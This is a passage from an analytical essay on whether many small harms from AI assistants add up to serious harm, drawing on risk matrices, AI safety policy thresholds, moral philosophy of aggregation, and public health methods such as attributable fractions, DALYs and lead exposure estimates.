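| British Def Stan 00-56, issue 2 (A is the highest class, D the lowest) | B | C |
| IMO (highest score 11) | 8 | 5 |
| US Army (highest score 4.4) | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Three-by-three matrix that meets Cox's conditions | Green | Green |

Only the Army's matrix ranks the rare catastrophe above the frequent minor harm. Its scores match a weighted sum of severity (0.6) and likelihood (0.4), and Wall notes that the Army does not explain these weights. Swapping them would reverse the order. A matrix therefore need not favour catastrophes over frequent minor harms, and whether it does may depend on an unexplained choice of weights.

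Cox also warned that matrices can be "worse than useless" when severe harms are rare and mild ones common. Suppose severity and likelihood always add to 0.75, and a two-by-two matrix divides each scale at 0.5. A harm with severity 0.6 and likelihood 0.15 is graded medium, with a risk (severity times likelihood) of 0.09. A harm with severity 0.4 and likelihood 0.35 is graded low, even though its risk is higher, at 0.14.

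Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for this error in Canadian data on twelve infections that donated blood can carry. The more severe infections were much rarer, which is the condition Cox warned about, but the matrix graded no smaller risk above a larger one. The error appeared only after they added hypothetical infections with the same pattern. They concluded that the problem was real but limited in practice, and that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

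Their figures also show why a sum needs a counterfactual baseline. Epstein–Barr virus has the highest calculated risk, at 90, because nine in ten donors carry it. HIV has a risk of 0.1, even though they rated it a thousand times more severe. But then most patients probably carry Epstein–Barr too, and a transfusion would not give them anything new.

Matrices have a more basic limit when harm is spread over many people. The likelihood scale stops at "frequent" or "almost certain", so a harm that happens 2,000 times a year may get the same likelihood grade as one that happens 20 times. The number of victims then affects the result only if the analyst includes it in the severity. An analyst who enters the medicine example as "one patient injured, almost certain" will get a much lower overall grade than one who enters "2,000 patients injured, almost certain".

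### How division hides a total

The UK Ministry of Defence warns about "accident splitting", in which an analyst defines one safety issue as two or more accidents and each appears to have a lower risk. It adds that risk matrices don't help people understand the total risk because they deal with issues one at a time. According to an international standard quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, no particular number of low risks on a risk matrix is equivalent to a medium one.

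AI safety policies assess harm separately for each company and each release. Suppose the 2,000 injuries in the medicine example come from five companies that each release ten models a year.

2,000 ÷ 5 = 400 injuries per company

400 ÷ 10 = 40 injuries per release

With a floor of 50 injuries per release, no release counts, even if the policy has no single-incident clause and adds up all the injuries from each model. Yet the total is 40 times the floor. Frequent releases split the harm even if nobody intends it. A company that causes 400 injuries a year, spread equally across its releases, would exceed the floor with seven releases but not with eight, which would cause 50 injuries each. A yearly floor for each company would catch this case, but it would miss 50 small companies that caused 40 injuries each.

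The choice of baseline can also hide the total. If one company withdrew its model, its users might switch to a rival's model that makes the same mistakes, and the number of injuries would hardly change. Each of the five companies could truthfully claim that its own model adds almost no injuries, even though the five models together cause 2,000. A baseline without any generative AI, like the one in Google's framework, avoids this problem.

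Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, raised a related objection to the first edition of Anthropic's policy, which defined catastrophes as devastation "directly caused by an AI model". She pointed out that several models could each stay below the threshold but together exceed it. The word "directly" could also exclude gradual routes to catastrophe, such as misinformation campaigns that destroy trust in democratic institutions. She suggested simulating how models interact and tracing long causal chains, but conceded that both would be very hard to do reliably.

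The division example is simpler. It involves no catastrophe and no interaction between models, so finding the total would take addition rather than simulation.

### Severity and prevalence

Chen, Atkinson and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Harms*, reviewed 200 studies of harms from large language models. Some studies concentrated on worst cases such as biological weapons, while others tallied small everyday errors. Chen and colleagues describe this as a tension between severity (how bad each case is) and prevalence (how common the cases are). They recommend measuring both, using counts of known incidents and either user surveys or overall error rates, but they did not estimate how common any of the harms were.

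One of their examples of a severe but infrequent failure is a medical assistant that gives fatal advice. But as in the medicine example, a failure that is rare for each user can be common across a large service. An incident database would contain only the cases that someone noticed, connected with the assistant and reported.

The choice of statistic can also change which problem looks worst. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three AI models judged the answers for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and epistemic unreliability, which covers failures such as false statements. On average, epistemic unreliability was the worst of the four problems in all eleven models. But in the worst 5% of results for each problem, bias was more severe than epistemic unreliability in nine of the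 eleven.

Abhishek and colleagues wanted to show that averages hide rare, severe failures, whereas the complaint against severity tiers is that they hide small, widespread harms. Their results support both points, because a company would work on different problems if it ranked them by average scores than if it ranked them by extreme ones. The results do not show how much harm either kind of problem causes, because the scores are AI judges' ratings of single answers to deliberately sensitive prompts.

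### Trajectory neglect

Li and colleagues argue that people overlook these harms, not just omit them from their rules. They define *trajectory neglect* as underestimating harms that depend on a history of AI use or deployment. They argue that it happens when safety work prioritizes vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents, and they trace it to salience, attribution and measurement.

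A dangerous answer is easier to notice because people can copy it and show it to others, whereas a user's slow loss of interest in other views leaves no such record. It is also hard to tell what caused such a change, because users bring their own beliefs and troubles to the conversation. If someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the isolation may be why they use it, or both.

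Measuring effects on users is harder than testing outputs, which has a clear target and repeatable scoring, because researchers studying users have to choose an outcome, a period and a baseline. An average may hide a badly affected group, but a poorly designed search through subgroups can find effects that are not real.

The medicine example presents all three difficulties, but it involves no trajectory, because a single wrong answer is enough to cause the harm. The thesis applies better to narrowed views and dependence. For these harms, a summed rule that multiplied the harm of one reply by the number of replies could mislead. Li and colleagues stress that accumulation is more than a count of small failures. Repetition can make a claim seem more credible, so the tenth reply may do more damage than the first. A later reply can also correct the mistake.

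Li and colleagues wrote a position paper that proposes mechanisms to investigate but reports no measured effects. Showing that people underestimate these harms would require measuring both how large the harms are and how seriously safety researchers take them, and they measured neither. Their narrower point, that a sample of acceptable answers cannot establish that an assistant is safe to use every day for months, does not depend on those measurements.

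### Whether neglect follows

A worst-case rule leaves out total harm by design, but that amounts to neglect only if nobody else counts it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind treats severe harms separately because developers cannot wait for a severe harm to happen before deciding how to prevent it. Shah and colleagues say that other risks are important too, but leave them outside the paper's scope.

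In their terms, the medicine example is a "mistake", because the AI system does harm without realising it. They expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with mistakes, and one measure they recommend is staged deployment, which means releasing a system gradually.

A staged release has the same weakness as monitoring if staff look only for incidents. Suppose a company first offers the assistant in the medicine example to 1 million of the 100 million users for a month. At the example's rates, about 1,700 of them would form a mistaken belief, and one or two would suffer a serious injury. Staff who waited for injury reports would probably see no reason to stop, but staff who compared the beliefs of a large sample of users with those of similar non-users could find the problem before the full release. If a company or a regulator routinely made this comparison, someone would be considering the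 total harm even if the release rule still ignored it.

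## Do many small harms add up to a serious wrong?

If a company learned that its assistant's small harms add up to a large total, it could reply that a million trivial losses are still trivial. Philosophers have debated that reply since the 1980s, mostly through invented cases about torture, pollution and headaches. Many who favour adding up small harms are consequentialists, who judge an act by its results. Their main opponents think we should compare people's claims one at a time.

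### The harmless torturers

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turned a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim was in severe pain. The torturers then changed their method, and each pressed a button that turned the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffered as much as before, but no torturer made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

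Parfit thought that each torturer still acts just as wrongly, and offered two explanations. One is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. If so, each torturer adds a thousand tiny amounts of pain, which together equal what he used to inflict on one person. The other is that each torturer knowingly belongs to a group that causes great suffering, even if he harms nobody by himself. Parfit accepted that pain can worsen unnoticeably, but preferred to rely on the group explanation because it is less controversial.

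He also showed what follows from denying that suffering can change unnoticeably. A thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart that carries it to a thousand intensely thirsty men, so each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Suppose that, once a man has a tenth of a pint, he cannot notice another thousandth, and that what he cannot notice cannot relieve his thirst. Then no pint after the hundredth helps anybody, and a man who drinks a full pint is no better off than one who drinks a tenth. This absurd conclusion follows unless "at least as bad as" fails to carry over from one step to the next.

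Parfit gives the everyday example of a commuter who drives instead of taking the bus and delays a thousand other people by two seconds each. The total delay is about 33 minutes, which may be far more than the driver saves. He thought people ignore such effects because common-sense morality suits small communities, where anyone who does great harm gives at least one person a serious complaint.

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg discussed the same pattern in *Harm to Others*. Kernohan, in *Rights against Polluters*, gives Feinberg's definition of an *accumulative harm*: a harm that many people's actions bring about, though no single person's action is enough to cause it. For example, exhaust from many cars can make the air unhealthy even though one car's exhaust harms nobody. Lichtenberg (2010), in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties*, argues that the traditional picture of harm, in which one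 person's separate act has measurable consequences for particular people, no longer fits such cases. A single-incident clause relies on much the same picture.

### Which torturer is the company?

An assistant that gradually narrows one user's views over a thousand replies resembles the torturer in Derek Parfit's "Bad Old Days" example, who inflicts severe pain on one victim by turning a switch a thousand times, although the victim can't perceive the effect of any single turn. The replies all come from the same company and affect the same person, so the company would have a poor defence if it argued that no single reply made a noticeable difference.

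Five companies whose assistants each add slightly to everyone's misplaced confidence are closer to the harmless torturers, and Parfit's group explanation applies to them. Under that explanation, however, people act wrongly when they know what their group is doing, and a company that never measures the combined effect does not know, though its ignorance is a weak excuse if it could easily have measured it.

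The hardest case for a critic of the companies is a single assistant that makes 100 million people very slightly too confident and does nothing worse. Parfit describes a similar case, in which only one torturer turns up one morning and the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. The torturer presses his button once, which makes nobody's pain noticeably worse, and he belongs to no group that does. Parfit was inclined to think this torturer acts wrongly, but many people he knew disagreed, and he did not find their view implausible. A company could therefore accept everything Parfit argued about groups and still deny that its own tiny effect on everyone is wrong. The denial is less convincing if other companies, rather than natural causes, are responsible for the rest of the distortion.

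### Does an imperceptible contribution make a difference?

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tried to condemn such acts without appealing to groups at all. He began with what he calls triggering cases, in which most acts change nothing and a few change a great deal. Suppose a butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have sold. Of every 25 purchases, 24 have no effect, and one causes the farm to raise and kill 25 more birds. A shopper who doesn't know the count should expect to cause the death of one chicken:

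1/25 × 25 = 1

This is the same as if the butcher replaced each bird as it sold. Kagan grants an exception for a shopper who knows exactly how many other people will buy a chicken that day. If she knows the number is 66, hers is the 67th and triggers nothing. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against this appeal to expected consequences. According to the philosopher Richard Chappell's blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), one of Budolfson's points is that supply chains contain buffers. Someone who knew about them could be confident of being far from any threshold, so the average would overstate the effect of one purchase.

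In the medicine example, by contrast, a patient who takes two drugs that interact is injured whether or not 24 others have taken them too.

Kagan then turned to cases like the torture machine, where each act seems to make only an imperceptible difference. He argued that no case can really work this way. When asked whether he is in pain, the victim says no with every switch off and yes with all thousand on. If every setting felt the same as the one before, his answer could never change. So at least one switch must change how he feels, even if he would miss the change when comparing two neighbouring settings. The difference might be as slight as reporting mild discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10. Anyone who turns a switch therefore has some chance of making the pain worse, so the torture machine is another triggering case.

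Nefsky replied in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) that Kagan had dismissed these cases too quickly. "In pain" is a vague description, like "bald" or "a heap". There may be a range of settings, between those where the victim clearly feels no pain and those where he clearly does, in which he could reasonably say either that he is in pain or that he isn't. His answer has to change at some switch, but that switch need not have changed what he feels.

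In another post, *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), Chappell defended the consequentialist side. He thinks "no difference" cases are always misdescribed, because either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few make a large one, and the expected harm is much the same either way. This is convincing if pain comes in finer degrees than our vague words for it can distinguish, which Nefsky's supporters would contest. More recently, *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* proposed that in some cases there may be no fact about whether one contribution plays any causal role.

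The same dispute arises for belief. Take the user whose assistant keeps confirming his distrust, and suppose a researcher asks him after every reply whether most people can be trusted. He says yes at the start and no after a thousand replies. Kagan would infer that some reply made a real difference to him, while Nefsky could say that his answer merely changed somewhere in the vague range between trust and distrust. If one company's assistant sent all thousand replies, we can hold the company responsible for the change without settling the dispute. The dispute matters more if he spread his questions over several companies' assistants.

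### Scanlon's transmitter room

Parfit and Kagan both assume that enough small harms are a serious matter. T. M. Scanlon denied this in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. On this view, only individuals can object to a principle, so many people's small complaints do not add up to a large one.

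Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes Scanlon's best-known example. Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, mashing his hand and giving him "extremely painful shocks". His injury will not get worse if he waits, but freeing him would mean stopping the transmission for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match with an hour left to play. Scanlon thought we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything close to what Jones is suffering. Bertram doubted that this conviction is commonly held.

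Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argued that enough headaches can outweigh a death. A great many sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, enough headaches are worse than a sprain, and enough mutilations are worse than a death. If enough instances of each harm on the scale are worse than one instance of the next harm up, and "worse than" is transitive, then some number of headaches is worse than a death.

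Norcross also tried to make this conclusion less shocking. The United States could save many lives with a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour, but most people don't think it is obliged to have one. They accept some deaths for the convenience of many. Nobody can identify the victims of a higher speed limit, but Norcross argues that this makes no moral difference. In his example, a governor learns that a few people have survived a disaster in New York. Having them listed by name and shot would be morally no different from dropping a hydrogen bomb on them without finding out who they were. The same reasoning applies to patients whose doctors never connect their injuries with an AI assistant.

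In *Aggregating harms*, Carlson (2008) replied that Norcross's main argument depends on a false assumption and that his comparison with speed limits is dubious. The chain has a gap because, even if enough slightly smaller harms can outweigh any harm, the steps may shrink so quickly that they never get down to a headache. For example, a series that falls from 1 to 3/4, 5/8 and 9/16, halving its distance from 1/2 each time, never reaches 1/2. Norcross needs the steps to stay large enough to reach a headache, and someone who thinks death is special can deny that they do.

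### The middle view and the severity floor

Many people want to add up some harms and not others. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, notes that many would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden before saving one person from death. Many would also save that one person before sparing any number of people a very minor harm. He explains both judgements with a principle he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims, under which we should satisfy the greatest sum of claims but count a smaller claim only if it is close enough in strength to the strongest claim competing with it.

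*Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (2017) proposes a test for whether a claim is close enough in strength to the strongest competing claim to count. It counts if we could sympathise with the person's wish to put it first. We can sympathise with someone who would rather escape paralysis than save a stranger's life, but hardly with someone who would let the stranger die to get rid of a headache.

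Denying that enough small harms can outweigh a death can make choices circular. Norcross describes a runaway trolley whose driver can direct it towards one death, a million broken legs or ten billion mild headaches. Suppose one death is better than the broken legs, and the broken legs are better than the headaches, but the headaches are better than the death. Then whatever the driver picks, another option was better. Norcross considers this a good reason to accept that enough headaches can outweigh a death. Others will find circular choices easier to accept than killing someone to cure headaches.

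Voorhoeve's principle could justify a severity floor. It implies that when a company must choose between protecting people from an engineered pandemic and sparing billions of people a moment's confusion, the confusion does not count, however many people it affects. This choice is realistic because a safety team has limited time, and every test it runs leaves less time for other tests.

But this floor would set a minimum for how badly each person suffers, whereas OpenAI's and California's floors mainly set a minimum for how many people suffer. The middle view gives no reason to ignore 40 serious injuries because the floor is 50, or 2,000 because they came from separate incidents. A small harm also stops counting only when it competes with a much larger one. If correcting two million mistaken beliefs only meant briefly delaying a product, nobody's life would be weighed against the beliefs,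 and Voorhoeve's principle would let them count.

### A tiny loss to everyone, or a tiny chance of a grave loss

Compare the assistant in the medicine example, which gives each user a 1 in 50,000 chance of a serious injury, with one that causes each of its 100 million users a minute of needless worry and nothing worse. From a single user's point of view, both harms look negligible. By the end of the year, though, nobody who used the worrying assistant has a serious complaint, while about 2,000 users of the other one do. If injuries strike users independently, the chance that all of them escape is

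(1 − 1/50,000)^100,000,000 ≈ e^−2,000,

which is zero for every practical purpose.

Parfit treated ignoring very small chances and ignoring imperceptible effects as separate mistakes. He thought someone might plausibly say that an imperceptible benefit is no benefit, but not that "a very small chance is not a chance". He gave the example of engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. If each of a reactor's many parts has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any day, and there are many reactors, a catastrophe will happen fairly soon. In the survey article that Chappell discusses, Nefsky similarly distinguishes an extremely small chance of making a difference from a chance of making only a very tiny difference.

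Each of the 2,000 injured people has the same kind of complaint as Jones. The injury is plain even if its cause is unknown, as in Parfit's comparison to a cancer caused by a dose of radiation many years earlier. A company therefore cannot dismiss these injuries by citing the transmitter room or headache examples, because Scanlon objects to combining trivial complaints, and these are not trivial.

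A more serious objection concerns when to judge a complaint. Beforehand (*ex ante*), nobody knows who will be injured, and each user can complain only of a 1 in 50,000 risk. Afterwards (*ex post*), 2,000 people can complain of an injury. If we discount each claim by its probability, it might become too weak to count under Voorhoeve's principle, and there would again be nothing to add up. Defenders of the *ex post* view treat earlier risks only as evidence of who has a strong claim, which Kelleher finds implausible. But he also takes what he calls the argument from tiny risks as a reason to ask whether the *good* at stake, rather than the claim, is weighty enough. Protection from a grave injury would pass that test even when the chance of needing it is small.

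People accept small risks of grave harm for modest benefits. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, uses this to argue against the idea that a death is worse than any number of headaches. He thinks most of us would rather one person die than five million people each run a one in a million risk of dying, since we would expect five of them to die. He thinks we would also rather those five million people run the risk than all have a day-long headache. It follows that one death is better than five million day-long headaches.

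A company could defend itself with the same reasoning. If the assistant's answers are useful enough, every user might sensibly accept a 1 in 50,000 chance of injury. That is twenty times the probability in Norcross's example, though the harm need not be fatal. This is a good argument for releasing some assistants. But to make it, the company has to know how large the risk is and compare it with the benefits, so it can't treat the injuries as too small to count.

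### False beliefs that nobody acts on

In the medicine example, 1,998,000 people hold a mistaken belief and come to no serious harm. The 2,000 injuries already reflect the risk that such a belief will lead to injury, so counting that risk as a small harm to each of these people would count the same harm twice. The remaining question is whether a false belief is bad for a person apart from what it may lead to.

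If only pleasure and pain matter to how well a life goes, as hedonists hold, then a belief that never affects how someone feels does no harm. Kagan doubted that there could be pain nobody could feel, but he allowed that other parts of well-being might suffer imperceptible damage. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, agreed with Parfit that small effects on many people matter but objected to his using pain as the model of harm. She noted that after the Chernobyl explosion and the toxic leak at Bhopal, many people suffered effects that were allegedly imperceptible and painless but still slightly harmful. A false belief is also painless, but that doesn't settle whether it does harm.

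Feinberg holds that a person suffers harm in the usual legal sense when someone invades one of their interests, meaning the things in which they have a stake. A patient who takes a medicine every day has a stake in knowing what it does. The stake is less obvious for someone who asked about the same medicine out of curiosity and forgot the answer by the evening. That person arguably lost something too, since they wanted the truth and didn't get it, but the loss is about as slight as a loss can be, and Scanlon and Voorhoeve would refuse to weigh losses of that sort against a grave injury. The 1,998,000 beliefs are therefore weak grounds for calling the total serious, unless many of them concern things that the believers care about or will later have to decide.

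### Losses that people share

Some false beliefs do their damage through a decision that many people make together. Parfit's treatment of voting shows how large that damage could be. He cites an estimate that one vote in a large marginal American state has about a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. With 200 million Americans, as he assumes, the expected benefit of a vote for the better candidate is

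(average benefit × 200,000,000) ÷ 100,000,000 = 2 × average benefit.

By the same arithmetic, a false belief that deprived the better candidate of such a vote would do expected harm equal to twice what the average citizen loses under the worse candidate. The voter may never notice anything wrong. This shared loss is still a sum of individual losses, but they come from the election's result, and most fall on people whose own beliefs were true.

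A group can even decide worse when each of its members becomes better informed. Suppose three doctors vote on whether to use a new treatment, and each independently judges correctly 70% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least two of them are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

Now suppose all three doctors adopt the answer of the same assistant, which is right 75% of the time. Each doctor is right more often than before, but the majority's accuracy falls from 78.4% to 75% because the doctors no longer correct one another's mistakes. A researcher who accurately counted each doctor's false beliefs would record an improvement and miss the group's decline. So public deliberation can get weaker even when individuals' beliefs don't become less accurate.

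Kernohan argues that rights protect people poorly against harms that are both public and accumulative, and that regulators should instead aim to prevent harm to people's interests. This approach suits shared decisions, since a citizen has an interest in those decisions being good but no obvious right that her neighbours believe the truth. Some people also value open and varied public debate for its own sake, as they might value a landscape. *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity* (Munoz-Dardé 2019) explains that Scanlon's theory excludes direct appeals to such impersonal values from what we owe to each other. Someone who follows Scanlon could therefore object to bad decisions that citizens have to live with, but not to a decline in public debate that left every citizen's life as good as before.

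## How does public health measure harm that is small for each person?

Public health agencies add up small harms across whole populations every year, although philosophers disagree about whether such harms can be summed. Many common causes of illness raise each person's risk only slightly, so an agency that waited for striking individual cases would miss them. Some public health methods would also work for harm to beliefs, but others depend on facts about the body that have no counterpart in beliefs.

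### Many people at a small risk

Geoffrey Rose, an epidemiologist at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, explained in 1981 and 1985 how a small risk to many people can produce more cases than a large risk to a few. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. In the data he used, mothers under 30 had a risk of 0.7 per 1,000 births, while mothers aged 40 to 44 had a risk of 13.1, almost 19 times as high. But the younger women had 78% of all births, so they had 51% of the babies with Down's syndrome, compared with 13% for mothers aged 40 and over.

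Rose contrasted two ways of preventing disease. Under the high-risk strategy, doctors find and treat the people in most danger, such as those with very high blood pressure. Under the population strategy, a government tries to lower everyone's risk a little, for example by reducing the salt in ordinary food. Using data from the Framingham Study, a long-running study of heart disease in a Massachusetts town, Rose calculated that lowering the whole population's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg (from 130 to 120, for example) would prevent about 30% of the deaths attributable to blood pressure.

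The high-risk strategy also depends on predicting who will fall ill, which doctors do badly. In a British heart disease project, the men in most danger were the 2% who had both early signs of heart disease and other risk factors. Yet 78% of them had no heart attack in the next five years, and they accounted for only 12% of all the heart attacks.

Rose thought many diseases would need both strategies for a long time. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* adds that the high-risk strategy can be more efficient when many cases occur among people at high risk. Which strategy prevents more illness therefore depends on how the risk is spread, and that has to be measured first.

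Like a high-risk strategy in public health, a severity-tiered policy concentrates on an extreme, though it singles out dangerous models rather than vulnerable people. Either approach can leave most of the harm unaddressed if it occurs outside that extreme.

Rose also warned that a cause can be hard to find because it is everywhere. The whole distribution of blood pressure was higher among London civil servants than among Kenyan nomads, and comparing civil servants with each other would not have explained why. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, he wrote, studies of individuals would suggest that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Similarly, if nearly everyone relied on AI assistants that made the same mistake, comparing users with each other would not reveal its effect. Researchers would need to compare them with people, places or periods without the assistants.

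### The population attributable fraction

The *population attributable fraction* is the share of all cases of a harm that would not occur if an exposure were removed. The standard formula is

p(RR − 1) ÷ (1 + p(RR − 1)),

where p is the proportion of the population that is exposed and RR is the *relative risk*, meaning the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. The top line is the extra risk that the exposure adds to the population, as a multiple of the unexposed risk. The bottom line is the population's whole risk on the same scale.

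Take an exposure that affects 60% of people and has a relative risk of 1.05:

0.6 × 0.05 ÷ (1 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.03 ÷ 1.03 = 2.9%

Now take one that affects 0.1% of people and has a relative risk of 10:

0.001 × 9 ÷ (1 + 0.001 × 9) = 0.009 ÷ 1.009 = 0.9%

The table applies both to a town of 100,000 people in which 1% of unexposed people fall ill.

| | Common, weak exposure | Rare, strong exposure |
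|---|---|---|
| Exposed people | 60,000 | 100 |
| Cases among exposed people | 630 | 10 |
| Cases among unexposed people | 400 | 999 |
| All cases | 1,030 | 1,009 |
| Cases if nobody were exposed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases due to the exposure | 30 | 9 |

The weak exposure causes over three times as many cases but is much harder to notice. A doctor who saw all ten cases among the 100 people with the strong exposure would soon suspect the cause, but nobody could tell which 30 of the other 630 patients would have stayed well without the weak exposure.

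These results hold only if the exposure caused the difference in risk. If the 60,000 exposed people were slightly older than their neighbours, age alone might explain a relative risk of 1.05, and the true fraction would be zero. Only a very large difference between the groups could explain a relative risk of 10. The formula is therefore least reliable for the weak, common exposures that it is most needed for.

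Removing the exposure must also lower people's risk to that of the unexposed, which may not happen if they replace it with something equally harmful. One person's exposure must not change another person's risk. The fractions for different causes can add up to more than 100%, because a single case may need two causes and removing either would prevent it. *A Strategy for Comparing the Contributions of Environmental Chemicals* (Bellinger, 2011) describes how the World Health Organization (WHO) guards against double counting. For instance, the deaths attributed to all the causes of liver cancer can't total more than the known number of deaths from the disease.

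### A common unit for illness and death

An attributable fraction covers one disease at a time. To compare a cause of deafness with a cause of fatal heart attacks, health agencies use the *disability-adjusted life year*, or DALY, which represents one lost year of healthy life. They multiply the years people live in poor health by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death), then add the years lost to early death.

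Someone who dies 50 years early loses 50 DALYs. A thousand people who each spend one year with a condition weighted at 0.05 also lose 50 DALYs in total. Anyone who makes decisions by counting DALYs therefore accepts Norcross's view, which Scanlon rejected, that enough mild harms can outweigh a death.

The weights come from people's judgements. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates the toll of diseases and risks worldwide, first relied on panels of health professionals, then surveyed the general public for its 2010 edition. Interviewers described two people with different health problems and asked which was healthier, and statisticians converted the answers into a scale. They used answers to further questions, which compared programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent illness, to set how far each condition was from death on that scale.

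DALYs can also have a severity floor. Bellinger points out that the WHO's method counted only conditions with a diagnostic code. When researchers used it to estimate lead's effect on children's intelligence, they counted a child only if lead lowered the child's IQ to 70 or below, the level for mild intellectual disability. They therefore left out a fall from 110 to 100, even though they counted a fall from 71 to 70. An estimate meant to add up harm could thus omit most of the people affected.

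### Lead and children's IQ

A *dose-response curve* relates the amount of an exposure to the size of its effect. Some curves have a threshold, a dose below which nothing happens, while in others even the smallest dose does a little harm. Whether a curve has a threshold barely matters to a doctor treating a badly poisoned patient, but it can determine the total harm to a population, because most people receive small doses.

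Lead is the best-studied case. Before 1970, American doctors considered a child's exposure excessive at 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL), a level that often caused visible symptoms. By 1991 the limit was 10 µg/dL. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues, 2005) examined the effects of exposure below that limit, using pooled data on 1,333 children from Boston, Cincinnati, Cleveland, Rochester, Mexico City, Port Pirie in Australia, and Yugoslavia. Researchers had followed the children from birth or infancy, measured their blood lead several times and tested their IQ, mostly between the ages of about five and seven.

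Poorer families tend to have more lead around them and fewer advantages of other kinds, so a simple comparison would mislead. Lanphear and colleagues adjusted for the mother's IQ and education, the child's birth weight, the study site and a score for how stimulating the home was. After these adjustments, the estimated change in IQ was

−2.70 × ln(new blood lead ÷ old blood lead),

where ln is the natural logarithm. An increase from 2.4 to 30 µg/dL went with a loss of 6.9 IQ points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.2 to 9.4. More than half of the loss came at the bottom of the range:

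| Increase in blood lead (µg/dL) | IQ points lost |
|---|---|
| 2.4 to 10 | 3.9 |
| 10 to 20 | 1.9 |
| 20 to 30 | 1.1 |

They found no sign of a threshold, but their evidence about the lowest doses came from only 103 children (8% of the sample) whose blood lead level had never reached 7.5 µg/dL.

Claire Ernhart, originally one of the co-investigators, objected in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children* (2006) that the main analysis used the blood sample taken closest to the IQ test because it had the strongest association with IQ. She argued that this association might reflect family circumstances that the adjustments had not fully accounted for. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues replied in *Lead and IQ in Children* (2006) that they had decided beforehand to use whichever measure predicted IQ best, and that Ernhart had agreed. Their reply answers a charge of picking results afterwards, but a rule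 fixed in advance can still select a measure whose association with IQ partly reflects other factors.

*Erratum* (Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues, 2019) also corrected mistakes in the Boston data, including the use of the wrong type of IQ score. The US Environmental Protection Agency and others had concluded that the mistakes made little difference. The dispute about the lowest doses continued, and Van Landingham (2020) reanalysed the data and concluded that other factors might exceed or obscure the effect of lead below 5 µg/dL. Lanphear and colleagues could point to experiments on rodents and non-human primates, in which family circumstances play no part. It is reasonable to believe that low doses do harm, but the amount of harm is much less certain.

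### Adding up the points

Bellinger applied the pooled result to all 25.5 million American children aged up to five. He grouped them by blood lead level, multiplied the typical loss in each group by the number of children in it, and added the results.

| Blood lead (µg/dL) | Children | IQ points lost per child | Total points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.43 | 12,750,000 | 0.37 | 4,717,500 |
| 1.43 to 2.10 | 6,375,000 | 0.90 | 5,737,500 |
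| 2.10 to 2.98 | 3,825,000 | 1.30 | 4,972,500 |
| 2.98 to 3.80 | 1,275,000 | 1.73 | 2,205,750 |
| 3.80 to 7.50 | 765,000 | 2.88 | 2,203,200 |
| Over 7.50 | 510,000 | 6.10 | 3,111,000 |
| All | 25,500,000 | 0.90 | 22,947,450 |

The average loss from lead is 0.9 of an IQ point, far too little for a test to detect in one child. Each child with a brain tumour loses over 12 points, but these tumours are so rare that by Bellinger's method they account for only 37,288 lost points, about one six-hundredth of the total for lead. Children in the highest band of blood lead each lost the most, but together they accounted for 14% of the points lost to lead. The other 86% came from children whose blood lead was below the official level of concern at the time.

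Human action can also change the total. When Bellinger applied the same method to blood samples from 1976 to 1980, before the United States had finished removing lead from petrol, he estimated a loss of about 120 million IQ points.

Bellinger offered these as rough figures for comparing risks. Using the upper and lower limits of the pooled estimate, he got a range of 14.2 million to 31.3 million points. That range leaves out a large uncertainty about the lowest levels. A logarithmic curve would predict an infinite loss at zero, so he used a straight line of 0.51 points per µg/dL for levels up to 10. Researchers had estimated that slope only from 2.4 µg/dL upwards, but 46% of the total comes from the first two bands in the table, which lie wholly below 2.4.

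The result would change far more if lead did no harm below a threshold of 10 µg/dL. Bellinger assumed that children in the top band had a level of 15 and had lost one IQ point between 10 and 15. Counting only that loss gives a total of 510,000 points, a forty-fifth of his figure. Someone who rejected his estimate would therefore have more reason to question the dose-response curve than the multiplication.

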